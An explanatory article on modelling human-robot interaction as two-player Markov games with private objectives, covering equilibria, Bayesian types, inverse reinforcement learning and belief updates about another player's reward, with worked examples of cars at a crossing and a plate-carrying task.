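# Human-robot interaction as a two-player Markov game with private objectives

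## What is a Markov game, and what changes when objectives are private?

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act step by step in a shared, changing situation. What happens next depends only on the present situation and everyone's actions in it, and each participant collects its own rewards. In robotics, the two-player version describes a person and a robot whose actions affect each other, such as a driver and an automated car meeting on a road, or someone laying a table with a robot's help. The two seldom know each other's objectives exactly. The person may not know how heavily the robot is programmed to weigh a delay, and the robot has no direct access to the person's wishes, so each has to rely on the other's visible actions.

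Two cars approaching a crossing without signals can illustrate the model. One comes from the south and the other from the west, and they will arrive at about the same time. Both drivers want to get through quickly without a collision, so the sensible action for each depends on what the other is about to do.

### One car on an empty road

Without the western car, the southern driver faces a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a single decision-maker acting over time. The *state* holds everything about the present that matters for the future, here the car's position and speed. In each state the driver picks an *action*, such as braking or accelerating, and the *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action, with some randomness if the road is wet. Every step brings a *reward*, a number that goes up with progress and down with, say, hard braking. The *horizon*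 is the number of steps that count. If there is no last step, modellers usually multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that play continues after the current move. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Markov" means that the dynamics depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

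The driver wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, and can find it without comparing whole journeys. Let $V(x)$ be the most that any policy can expect to collect from state $x$. Then

$$V(x) = \max_u \Big[ r(x,u) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\, V(x') \Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $u$ and $P$ gives the odds of each next state $x'$. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a tiny case, a corridor of three cells in which a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell pays 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.976. One cell further back the same calculation gives about 0.857. At each cell the walker only has to compare a short list of numbers and take the largest.

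### Adding the second car

The western driver may brake precisely because the southern car is speeding up. A model that treats the western car as part of the dynamics, as a moving obstacle with some probability of being in the way, leaves out this response. Littman objected to this treatment because it fixes the other party's behaviour. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes automated cars that plan around people as obstacles and are so cautious that they never merge onto a highway, or get stuck at four-way stops.

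In a two-player Markov game, the next state depends on both players' actions, so the dynamics are $P(x' \mid x, u_1, u_2)$, and each player has its own reward function, $r_1(x,u_1,u_2)$ or $r_2(x,u_1,u_2)$. In the standard version, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. If the two reward functions are identical, the players form a team. If one is the negative of the other, the game is *zero-sum*, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A *general-sum* game allows any mixture of agreement and conflict. Driving is general-sum because a collision is bad for both drivers, but each would rather the other one waited.

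If the western driver's policy never changed, the southern driver's problem would reduce to a Markov decision process whose dynamics include that policy. The optimal policy for that process is the southern driver's *best response*. But the western driver is optimising too, so its policy may change, and the southern driver's earlier best response may then perform poorly.

### Two drivers who know everything

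The table below reduces the game to the single moment when both drivers must commit. The payoffs come from the game of chicken in Garrido-Merchán, with labels changed to suit a crossing. Each cell lists the southern driver's payoff first.

| | Western car eases off | Western car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Southern car eases off** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Southern car drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both slow down, each loses a little time. If only one does, it has to stop while the other goes through. If neither does, they collide.

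If the western car drives on, the southern driver gets 2 by easing off and 0 by driving on, so easing off is the best response. If the western car eases off, the southern driver does better by driving on, getting 7 instead of 6. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. If neither driver randomizes, this game has two equilibria, in each of which one car drives on and the other eases off. Both easing off has the largest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by driving on instead.

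There is also an equilibrium in which each driver eases off with probability 2/3. Both actions are then worth 14/3, about 4.67, so neither driver can gain by changing the odds, but the cars collide in one encounter out of nine. The general theory has to allow random choices like these, because John Nash's 1950 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium holds only if players may randomise.

Both drivers know the whole table, but it doesn't determine who goes. They crash if each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, and both slow down if each acts on the one that suits the other. They need something outside the game, such as a traffic rule or a local habit, to settle it. Dragan gives this as one reason for not modelling people as solvers of the full game: once the two reward functions differ, the game will have many equilibria, and even a robot that could compute them all would not know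 which one the person is using. The claim is a little too strong in general, since the prisoner's dilemma has differing rewards and exactly one equilibrium, but it clearly holds at a crossing. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) assume that both players settle on the same equilibrium, and they list this as a limitation.

In a game with many steps, this difficulty also affects earlier states. Every state has a payoff table like this one, except that each entry is now an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that pair of actions leads to. The single driver could choose the largest number in a list, but each cell here holds two numbers, one for each driver, so there is no largest entry. The value of reaching the crossing is 7 or 2 to the southern driver, depending on which equilibrium the two will follow there, so a driver still fifty metres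 away already needs to predict who will yield.

### When the payoffs are private

So far each driver could see the other's payoffs in the table, which real drivers can't do. The western driver may be late for a flight or out for a Sunday drive, and the payoffs would be different in each case.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained why game theory had made so little progress on games where players don't know each other's payoffs. The southern driver's choice depends on a guess about the western driver's payoffs, on a guess about what the western driver guesses about the southern driver's payoffs, and so on. In probabilities, this means a distribution over payoff functions, then a distribution over such distributions, without end.

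Harsanyi modeled private payoffs by imagining a lottery before play begins. The lottery draws a *type* for each player, which fixes that player's payoffs and whatever else it knows privately. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the lottery's odds, called the *common prior*. Both players now know the rules, and each is unsure only of the other's draw, much as card players cannot see each other's hands. Game theory already had tools for such games. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, called a *Bayesian game*.

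His example is price competition between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial reserves. The lottery draws these, along with how much each firm has found out about its rival, so a type can include what a player knows as well as what it wants. A type can also include abilities, because an action that a player cannot take is equivalent, for the analysis, to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

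Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two types and $p(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for the common prior. A strategy is now a plan that assigns an action to every type the player might have: what to do if late, what to do if not. Player 1's *belief* about the other is the prior after taking its own type into account,

$$b_1(\theta_2) = \frac{p(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta_1,\theta')}.$$

If the lottery draws the types independently, this is the prior probability of $\theta_2$. Otherwise, a player's own type gives information about the other player's type. For example, a driver who is late because of a snowstorm has reason to think the other driver is late too. The players' guesses about each other's guesses no longer need separate treatment, because anyone who knows $p$ can work out what each type of the other player believes.

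In the crossing example, suppose that a fraction $c$ of western drivers are cautious. For a cautious driver, driving on is worth 5 if the southern car eases off and 0 if it does not, while easing off is worth 6 and 2 in the same two cases. Cautious drivers therefore always ease off. Other western drivers have the payoffs in the table, and the southern driver cannot tell the types apart. If the ordinary western drivers all drive on, the southern driver can expect $7c$ from driving on and $6c + 2(1-c)$ from easing off, so driving on is better when $c$ exceeds 2/3. Above that share, driving on is better for the southern driver whatever the ordinary western drivers do, so their best response is to ease off too. The equilibrium in which the southern car gives way no longer exists. (The equilibrium here is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type does its best given its belief.) The ordinary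 drivers' payoffs have not changed, but they have lost the better of their two possible outcomes because they look the same as the cautious drivers.

A player can also benefit from being hard to tell apart from others. In a market-entry game that Garrido-Merchán solves, an established firm that can't tell weak newcomers from strong ones does better to fight them only if fewer than a third are strong, so a weak newcomer benefits when enough of the others are strong.

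All this depends on the common prior, which Harsanyi treated as a condition that could fail. Players' beliefs are *consistent* if they can all be derived by conditioning one shared distribution, and the lottery can represent only consistent beliefs. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that such a distribution is essentially unique when it exists. For inconsistent beliefs, the economist Reinhard Selten suggested to him a variant that treats each type as a separate player and needs no shared distribution. Two drivers from the same town may well have a similar sense of how many locals are cautious, but it is much less clear where shared odds would come from when a person meets a delivery robot for the first time.

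When the game lasts several steps, unlike in the one-shot game, early moves are evidence about a driver's type, because the type stays the same while the state changes. A western car that keeps its speed at forty metres probably has an impatient driver, so the southern driver's belief shifts toward that type. The western driver can foresee this shift when deciding whether to slow down.

### How the model reached robotics

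The dynamic part of the theory is older than the part about private information, and began with Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game and credit him with proving that it has a *stationary* equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current state. He assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1, a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. His proof covered only two players with opposed interests. In 1964 Fink extended the existence result to many players and general-sum rewards, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* presents this extension alongside Shapley's result. The theory would not cover the crossing without it. Little besides existence carries over to general-sum games, though.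 In the zero-sum case each state has a single value and repeated updating converges to it, while general-sum games again raise the question of which equilibrium to expect.

Littman brought the model to machine learning in 1994, again for the zero-sum case, and tested it on a toy soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained some policies with Q-learning, a method designed for Markov decision processes, and they beat a randomly moving opponent in more than 99% of games. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers. Two policies trained with a modified method, which solves a small zero-sum game at every state, won 35% and 37.5% of their games. Q-learning looks for a deterministic policy, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Littman acknowledged that a zero-sum model cannot represent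 cooperation. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extended his framework to two-player general-sum games.

In 2017 Dragan modeled human-robot interaction in general as a game of this kind, in which the person and the robot have separate reward functions with parameters $\theta_H$ and $\theta_R$. Neither side necessarily knows the other's parameters. Two years later Losey and Sadigh added Harsanyi's prior and belief updates. In their version, the person knows the distribution from which $\theta_R$ is drawn and updates a belief about $\theta_R$ while watching the robot act. The robot knows both sets of parameters from the start, so only the person has parameters to infer.

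## How is an encounter between a person and a robot written as such a game?

Losey and Sadigh use an example small enough to write out in full, in which a person and a robot set a table. Both want as many plates on it as possible, but each would rather the other carried them.

The state $x$ is the number of plates on the table. At each step the robot chooses an action $u_R$ and the person chooses $u_H$, and either can bring 0, 1 or 2 plates. The next state is $x' = x + u_R + u_H$. A general game has some function $x' = f(x, u_R, u_H)$ or, if transitions are random, a probability for each next state. Carrying reduces the robot's reward by $\theta_R u_R^2$ and the person's by $\theta_H u_H^2$ at each step, and a prohibitive penalty stops them from carrying at the same time. After the last step, each receives one point per plate on the table. In general, the rewards are functions $r_R(x,u_R,u_H;\theta_R)$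 and $r_H(x,u_R,u_H;\theta_H)$. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its own rewards over the horizon, which is two steps here.

The *reward parameters* $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ measure how much the robot and the person dislike carrying. Bringing $u$ plates in one step is worth $u - \theta u^2$ to the player who does it, which is $1-\theta$ for one plate and $2-4\theta$ for two. A player left to do the work alone therefore brings two plates per step if its parameter is below 1/3, one if between 1/3 and 1, and none if above 1. Suppose $\theta_R$ is 0.2 and $\theta_H$ is 0.25, so that either player would bring all four plates if the other brought none. If the robot brings them, it ends with 2.4 and the person with 4. If the person brings them, the person ends with 2 and the robot with 4. Both outcomes are equilibria when the parameters are common knowledge, so the two players face the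 same difficulty as the drivers at the crossing.

The specification must also include what each player knows at the start. In the plate game, only $\theta_R$ is private, and in one version its prior is uniform between 0 and 1.5. If the robot did the carrying and considered only its own costs, a person with this prior would expect two plates with probability 2/9, one with probability 4/9 and none with probability 1/3. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general case, in which a joint prior $P_0(\theta_R,\theta_H)$ covers both players' parameters and each player sees only its own.

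Finally, there is what the players observe as they go along. In this general version both see the state and each other's past actions, so the robot's policy can use the whole history,

$$u_{R,t} = \pi_R(x_0,\dots,x_t,\; u_{R,0},\dots,u_{R,t-1},\; u_{H,0},\dots,u_{H,t-1};\; \theta_R),$$

and the person's policy has the same form with $\theta_H$. The dynamics are still Markov, but past actions matter to each player as evidence about what the other one wants. The players do not see each other's rewards. A robot that could read off the person's reward after every step could often just solve for $\theta_H$.

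### Simultaneous moves, turns and leaders

In the plate game, both players choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's current action. In other models, they take turns. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) let the robot act first and the person respond after seeing the action, like a supervisor who can step in. Simultaneous play is then the special case in which the person's policy ignores the robot's current action. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have the person go first in a block-building task. After the person places a block, the robot updates its belief about the intended shape and then places a block itself.

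The order of moves affects what an action can communicate. If both players move simultaneously, the robot can use what it learns from the person's action only in the next round, so the person's action in the final round communicates nothing useful. If the person moves first, the robot can use that information in the same round, so the person can communicate even in a single-round game.

Leader-follower models, also called Stackelberg games, build on this order. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) defines the two kinds of equilibrium side by side. In a Nash equilibrium, each player optimises with the other's action held fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader knows that the follower will respond to whatever the leader does. With the robot leading, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ standing for total rewards,

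$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, g(u_R)\big), \qquad g(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H).$$

The driver who leads goes first at the crossing. If the southern driver leads and drives on, the western driver's best response is to ease off, which gives the western driver 2 instead of 0 and the southern driver 7. If the southern driver eased off instead, the western driver would drive on and the southern driver would get only 2.

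The order of play also changes what a driver can learn from the other's behaviour. A cautious western driver always eases off when the two choose simultaneously. As leader, the same driver gets 5 by driving on, because the southern car then gives way, and only 2 by easing off, because the southern car then goes first. So both cautious and ordinary leaders drive on. A southern driver who sees the western car drive on can conclude that the western driver is not cautious if she assumes simultaneous moves, but learns nothing if she assumes that the western driver is leading. A wrong assumption about the order of play can therefore produce a wrong belief about objectives, even if the reward functions and the prior are right.

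Many robot planners treat the robot as the leader for the whole encounter. In the form Sagheb and colleagues describe, the robot chooses its full sequence of actions and predicts that the person will respond with the sequence that is best for the person. This assumes that the person knows the robot's entire plan in advance, and that the robot already knows the person's reward function or has learned it from earlier data.

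A Stackelberg equilibrium depends on who leads, so someone has to decide the order of play. *Who Plays First?* (2024) considers aircraft whose traffic controller can compute the best order and announce it, whereas nobody announces an order at a crossing without signals. In one of the paper's examples, the best order is a jet, then a helicopter, then a quadrotor.

No single order of play fits all the data on real traffic. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) extracted nearly 12,000 interactions between vehicles from six driving datasets and recorded when each vehicle's speed departed from what its route alone would explain. They classed an interaction as concurrent if all these changes fell within 400 milliseconds. In one of the datasets, 59% of merges were concurrent and 37% were sequential, while 44% of interactions on crossing or opposing paths were concurrent and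 49% were sequential. In most sequential interactions, the vehicles kept a stable order instead of alternating, which fits a game with a leader and a follower reasonably well.

But Li and colleagues also found that the vehicle that changed speed first did not always get a measurable response. Timing is only a rough guide to what each driver knew, because a driver who reacts very quickly counts as moving simultaneously, and a driver who slows down second may not have noticed the other car.

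### Fixed plans and policies that react

The modeler also chooses what the players can respond to after the start. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard extremes. In an *open-loop* game, each player sees only the initial state and fixes its whole sequence of actions from that. In a *feedback* game, each player sees the current state at every step and follows a policy, $u_t = \pi_t(x_t)$. The paper also covers cases in between, such as a game where one player can see another who cannot see it.

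For a single planner in a world without chance, a fixed plan does as well as a policy, because nothing unexpected happens. In a game, the two can lead to different equilibria even without chance. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing and one edges forward. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, this can't make the other car brake, because each driver treats the other's whole sequence of actions as fixed. In a feedback equilibrium, edging forward changes the state and the other driver's policy responds to the state, so the first driver considers that response when deciding whether to edge forward.

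*More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that the two kinds of equilibrium often differ greatly in general-sum games. Feedback equilibria are also generally much harder to compute, except in linear-quadratic games, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. This gives modellers a practical reason to choose fixed plans, even when they care about how one player influences the other. Some models use both fixed plans and feedback. Losey and Sadigh state their equilibrium conditions in terms of whole action sequences, but in their simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table, each player's force depends on the table's current position and velocity.

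A policy that reacts only to $x$ is still not enough when objectives are private. In the plate game, another plate is worth the same whether the table holds none or three, so a player who knows both parameters has no reason to act differently as the number of plates changes. But a person who doesn't know $\theta_R$ can learn about it from the robot's actions, such as bringing one plate when it could have brought two. The person's policy therefore needs the history, or a belief computed from it.

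### Objectives that stay fixed or drift

Most of these games keep the reward parameters fixed throughout, so everything a person does is evidence about the same values, and early evidence never goes out of date. This can be a poor assumption over weeks or months. Suppose a driver who has always given way to an automated car starts pushing through. If the parameters are fixed, the two main explanations are that the robot misjudged $\theta_H$ from the start, or that the driver has the same objective but has learned that the car always brakes.

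Sagheb and colleagues assume only that the robot's parameters are constant. They describe the person by a hidden strategy $z$, which might be how aggressively the person drives, and let it change:

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, u_{R,t}, u_{H,t}, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, u_{R,t}, u_{H,t}, \phi_t).$$

The function $g_s$ describes short-term changes in strategy. The variable $\phi$ affects how these changes happen and can shift over the long term. The robot's actions appear in both equations, so the way it drives now partly determines how the person will drive later. A change in $z$ can represent a change in what the person wants, a new habit, or a new expectation about the robot, and behaviour alone may not show which.

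The planning horizon matters more when people can change their behavior over time. Sagheb and colleagues divide a long interaction into $N$ encounters of $T$ steps each, such as a series of intersections. A robot has reason to consider what the person will learn from one encounter only if it plans beyond that encounter. In their studies, drivers gradually stopped yielding to a car that planned each encounter separately.

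### Different rewards and unknown rewards

Players can have different goals whether or not they know each other's goals. The drivers in the original payoff table had conflicting rewards, and both knew exactly what those rewards were. A person and a household robot may want the same result even though only the person knows what it is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the household case as a game. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out someone's reward function from their behaviour, usually assuming they act as if no one were learning from them. The cooperative version is a two-player Markov game in which both players receive the same reward, $R(x,u_H,u_R;\theta)$. The initial state and $\theta$ are drawn from a prior that both players know. $\theta$ then stays fixed, and only the person sees it. At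 each step both players see the state, choose their actions simultaneously and then see what the other did. More recent work, including that of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, calls this an *assistance game*.

A robot can share a person's reward without acquiring the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. The robot's reward should go up when the person gets coffee, but the robot does not need any coffee itself.

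*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also defines a version for teaching, in which the person and the robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then works alone. In its example, the person makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, so the robot should make only paperclips if $\theta$ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The person's two items are worth very little compared with the robot's output, so they matter mainly for what the robot can learn from them about $\theta$.

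*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) keeps most of this structure but makes the players opponents. The game is zero-sum, and only one player knows $\theta$. Both know the prior, move simultaneously, and see the state and past actions, but neither sees any rewards during play. The application is computer security, where an attacker may want to steal payment details or shut down machinery, and the defender has to protect the network while working out which. The attacker knows this and may act to hide its aim.

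Both of these games have only one unknown parameter, and it determines both players' rewards, so the uninformed player doesn't know its own reward function either. The household robot does not know what it is supposed to achieve, and the defender does not know which losses will be worst. The person in the plate game, by contrast, knows exactly how much carrying a plate reduces their own reward and is unsure only about the robot.

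A joint prior over $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ can obscure this difference. If the prior of Sagheb and colleagues always made the two parameters equal, and both players had the same reward function, their model would still not reproduce cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because each player sees its own parameter and would immediately know the other's. When both players know their own rewards, either can be uncertain about the other's only if the prior leaves open whether the two rewards match.

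Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, study mixed rewards where neither player knows the other's parameter. Each player's policy uses its own parameter and its current estimate of the other's. Soltanian and Zhang warn against a common simplification, in which a player assumes the other already knows its objective. If two cars at an intersection both make this assumption, each interprets the other's movements as a response to information the other doesn't have. This biases their estimates, and the cars may collide.

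*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2026) goes further with a game whose players do not know whether they want the same thing. Two people, or a person and a robot, approach each other in a corridor, and each privately wants either to pass or to meet.

The table crosses the relation between the rewards with who lacks information.

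| | Robot lacks information | Person lacks information | Both lack information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared rewards** | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The same game with the roles reversed | Corridor game when the wishes match (Jiang and colleagues) |
| **Opposed rewards** | Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with the robot as defender (Zhang and colleagues) | The same game with the person as defender | Corridor game when the wishes differ (Jiang and colleagues) |
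| **Mixed rewards** | The crossing with cautious drivers, if the southern car is automated | Plate game (Losey and Sadigh) | Two cars at an intersection (Soltanian and Zhang); two-sided prior, which also allows shared or opposed rewards (Sagheb and colleagues) |

A game's place in the table does not determine how the uninformed player should learn. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) studies a game with a shared cost that only the person knows, which puts it in the same cell as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine tries out actions or policies, observes how the person responds and moves toward the person's optimum without trying to reconstruct the cost function.

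### The corridor game

The corridor of Jiang and colleagues is a grid 11 cells long and 5 wide. The players start at random positions at opposite ends, and each receives a random objective, to pass or to meet. In every round both move forward and choose to go left, straight or right. After five rounds they are in the same row, where they either meet in one cell or pass each other. Each player receives a reward only at the end, 10 for achieving its objective and −10 for failing. There are four possible pairs of objectives, and each entry in the table below gives the first player's reward first.

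| First player wants to | Second player wants to | If they meet | If they pass | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | −10, −10 | 10, 10 | shared |
| meet | meet | 10, 10 | −10, −10 | shared |
| pass | meet | −10, 10 | 10, −10 | opposed |
| meet | pass | 10, −10 | −10, 10 | opposed |

If all four pairs of objectives are equally likely, each player begins with even odds of facing a partner or an opponent. A player who wants to meet and steps toward the other's column reveals something about its objective. This helps if the other player also wants to meet, but gives that player a chance to dodge if it doesn't.

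Jiang and colleagues trained the robot in this study by Q-learning, using the recent positions of both players. The robot does not calculate a belief about the other player's type. In some versions, they added a bonus for *transfer entropy*, which here measures how much the other player's past movements help to predict the robot's next action. The bonus encourages the robot to respond to the other player, and a penalty on transfer entropy encourages it to resist that influence. In simulations where both players had the same wish, two agents with the bonus succeeded in 92% of rounds, two trained without it in 64%, and two with the penalty in 50%, which is no better than random movement.

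The effect was much less clear with people. In a test with a physical robot, 21 participants walked toward it 80 times under each of two policies, one trained with the bonus and one with the penalty. Overall, participants' success did not differ significantly between the policies (p = 0.07). When the wishes matched, participants did somewhat better with the responsive robot, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). When the wishes conflicted, there was no clear difference (p = 0.51). An on-screen version with 26 people found a significant advantage for the responsive agent over the resistant one when the wishes matched (p = 0.022). The physical result points in the same direction but does not establish the effect by itself.

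Jiang and colleagues mention fatigue, the small sample and the specification of the game as possible reasons. Some participants may have stopped at a comfortable distance and believed they had met the robot, while the system recorded a pass. The game allows only two types of player, and neither has a parameter for personal space.

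## How does one player infer the other's objective from its actions?

Suppose an automated car is watching a person's car at the crossing, and starts with a belief $b(\theta)$ about the person's reward parameters. Let $h$ stand for everything the automated car has seen so far and $u$ for the person's next action. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$P(\theta \mid h, u) = \frac{P(u \mid h, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid h)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid h, \theta')\, P(\theta' \mid h)}.$$

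The term $P(\theta \mid h)$ is the old belief. The usual simplification is that for a given $\theta$ the person's action depends only on the current state $x$, so that earlier actions can be dropped from the first factor. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) makes this step for an operator steering a robot from a distance, where each observation combines the operator's commands and gaze. The update becomes

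$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(u \mid x, \theta),$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The next state adds no evidence of its own, because the dynamics are the same for every $\theta$ once $x$ and $u$ are known. (The simplification breaks down if the person is also learning about the car, since the same person may then act differently in the same state.)

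The inference requires only a prior and the *likelihood* $P(u \mid x, \theta)$, the probability that a person with parameters $\theta$ would take action $u$ in state $x$. Two robots with the same prior can watch the same driver and reach opposite conclusions if their likelihoods differ.

### How likely is each action?

If people always took their best action, the likelihood would be 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, and a single slip would rule out the person's true objective. Most models therefore treat people as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better actions more often:

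$$P(u \mid x, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(x,u;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(x,u';\theta)\big)}.$$

Here $Q(x,u;\theta)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $u$ in state $x$. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours better actions. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the person almost always chooses the best one.

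Suppose a driver is either hurried or patient, each with prior probability 0.5. A hurried driver gets a reward of 2 for going and 0 for waiting, while a patient driver gets 0 for going and 1 for waiting.

| | P(go) if hurried | P(go) if patient | Belief in "hurried" after one "go" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| **β = 0.1** | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

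With $\beta = 0.1$, the driver would have to go sixteen times in a row before the belief in "hurried" reached 0.91. Waiting is stronger evidence than going in this example. With $\beta = 1$, one "wait" lowers the belief in "hurried" from 0.5 to 0.14, because a hurried driver gives up 2 by waiting and a patient driver gives up 1 by going.

The observer seldom knows $\beta$, but can treat it as another unknown. *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models two cars at a crossing, where each driver is aggressive or not and chooses more or less noisily. This gives four types of driver and 16 possible pairs, and the update covers all 16. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses $\beta$ to detect when the model predicts a driver poorly. If a driver keeps doing things that the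 model makes improbable, the belief moves to low values of $\beta$, the predictions spread out, and the robot goes back to guarding against anything the other car could physically do. A low $\beta$ may mean that the driver is erratic or that the reward function is wrong, which is one reason to doubt $\beta$ as a description of people.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses an alternative to the Boltzmann form. It gives each goal a set of valid policies and averages the probability of the observed action over them. This helps when several sensible routes lead to the same goal, since a person who takes an unusual one need not count as irrational.

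### The value of an action in a game

In the hurried-or-patient example, the values of going and waiting were given. In a game, $Q$ depends on what the other player will do, so the observer also needs to estimate what the person expected the other player to do.

At the crossing, if the southern car eases off, an ordinary western driver gains 1 by driving on instead of easing off, while a cautious one loses 1. If the southern car drives on, both types lose 2 by driving on instead of easing off. Now suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the western car drives on. If its driver expected the southern car to ease off, an ordinary driver was about 2.7 times as likely as a cautious one to drive on. If its driver expected the southern car to drive on, both types were equally likely to drive on, so the southern driver learns nothing about the western driver's type.

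Chen and colleagues compute $Q$ by solving the game for each pair of types as though both drivers knew both types. The other driver's current action has not been observed yet, so they use the one from the previous time step. In the model of Tian and colleagues, the person may be leading or following. The robot solves the game for each role and updates a joint belief about the role and $\beta$, with the reward function held fixed. This addresses the risk of mistaking a leader for a follower, but it requires solving two games to interpret the same behavior.

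### A language model in place of the likelihood

Solving a planning problem for every possible goal soon becomes too slow. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) replaces this calculation with a language model. In its task, a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces on a small grid. The person and the robot each have a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side.

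The robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of four pictures that could be the person's objective. For each picture, the language model predicts what a person with that objective would plausibly do. A second step scores how compatible each prediction is with what the person has done. This score replaces $P(u \mid x,\theta)$ in Bayes' rule, and the resulting belief goes to the modules that plan the robot's moves and handle conversation.

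Five graduate students working with the robot needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 when the robot used the same planner but didn't estimate the person's picture. A policy trained by reinforcement learning averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration, so that figure isn't a completion time. A typical task allowed two belief updates, and the robot's average belief in the correct picture rose at both.

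With five people, a gap of 1.2 steps is only suggestive. The scores also may not behave like probabilities. The comparison covers the person's whole history of actions, so multiplying each new score into the previous belief would count the early actions more than once. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work.

### Hypotheses ruled out by mistake

Bayes' rule multiplies, so a type whose probability has reached zero stays there whatever the person does next. A noisy measurement or a likelihood that is too strict can be enough to cause this. Chen and colleagues guard against it by mixing some of the prior $b_0$ back in before each update:

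$$b(\theta) \leftarrow (1-\epsilon)\, b(\theta) + \epsilon\, b_0(\theta).$$

If the belief in "patient" has wrongly fallen to zero, mixing with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.5 lifts it to 0.025. If the driver then waits twice, with $\beta = 1$ and mixing before each update, the belief climbs to 0.53. Without mixing, it would stay at zero however many times the driver waited. The drawback is that the belief can never become certain, because mixing adds back a little of the prior at every step.

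### Inverse games

So far the observer has had a short list of types to compare. A planner for vehicles usually has to estimate continuous quantities, such as the point a driver is heading for, from noisy measurements of position. An *inverse game* is the problem of finding the parameters under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. The common version looks for the single best-fitting value:

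$$\max_{\theta,\,\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{u}} \; p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{subject to } (\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \text{ being a Nash equilibrium of the game with parameters } \theta,$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ stands for the measurements and $(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})$ for the full sequence of states and actions.

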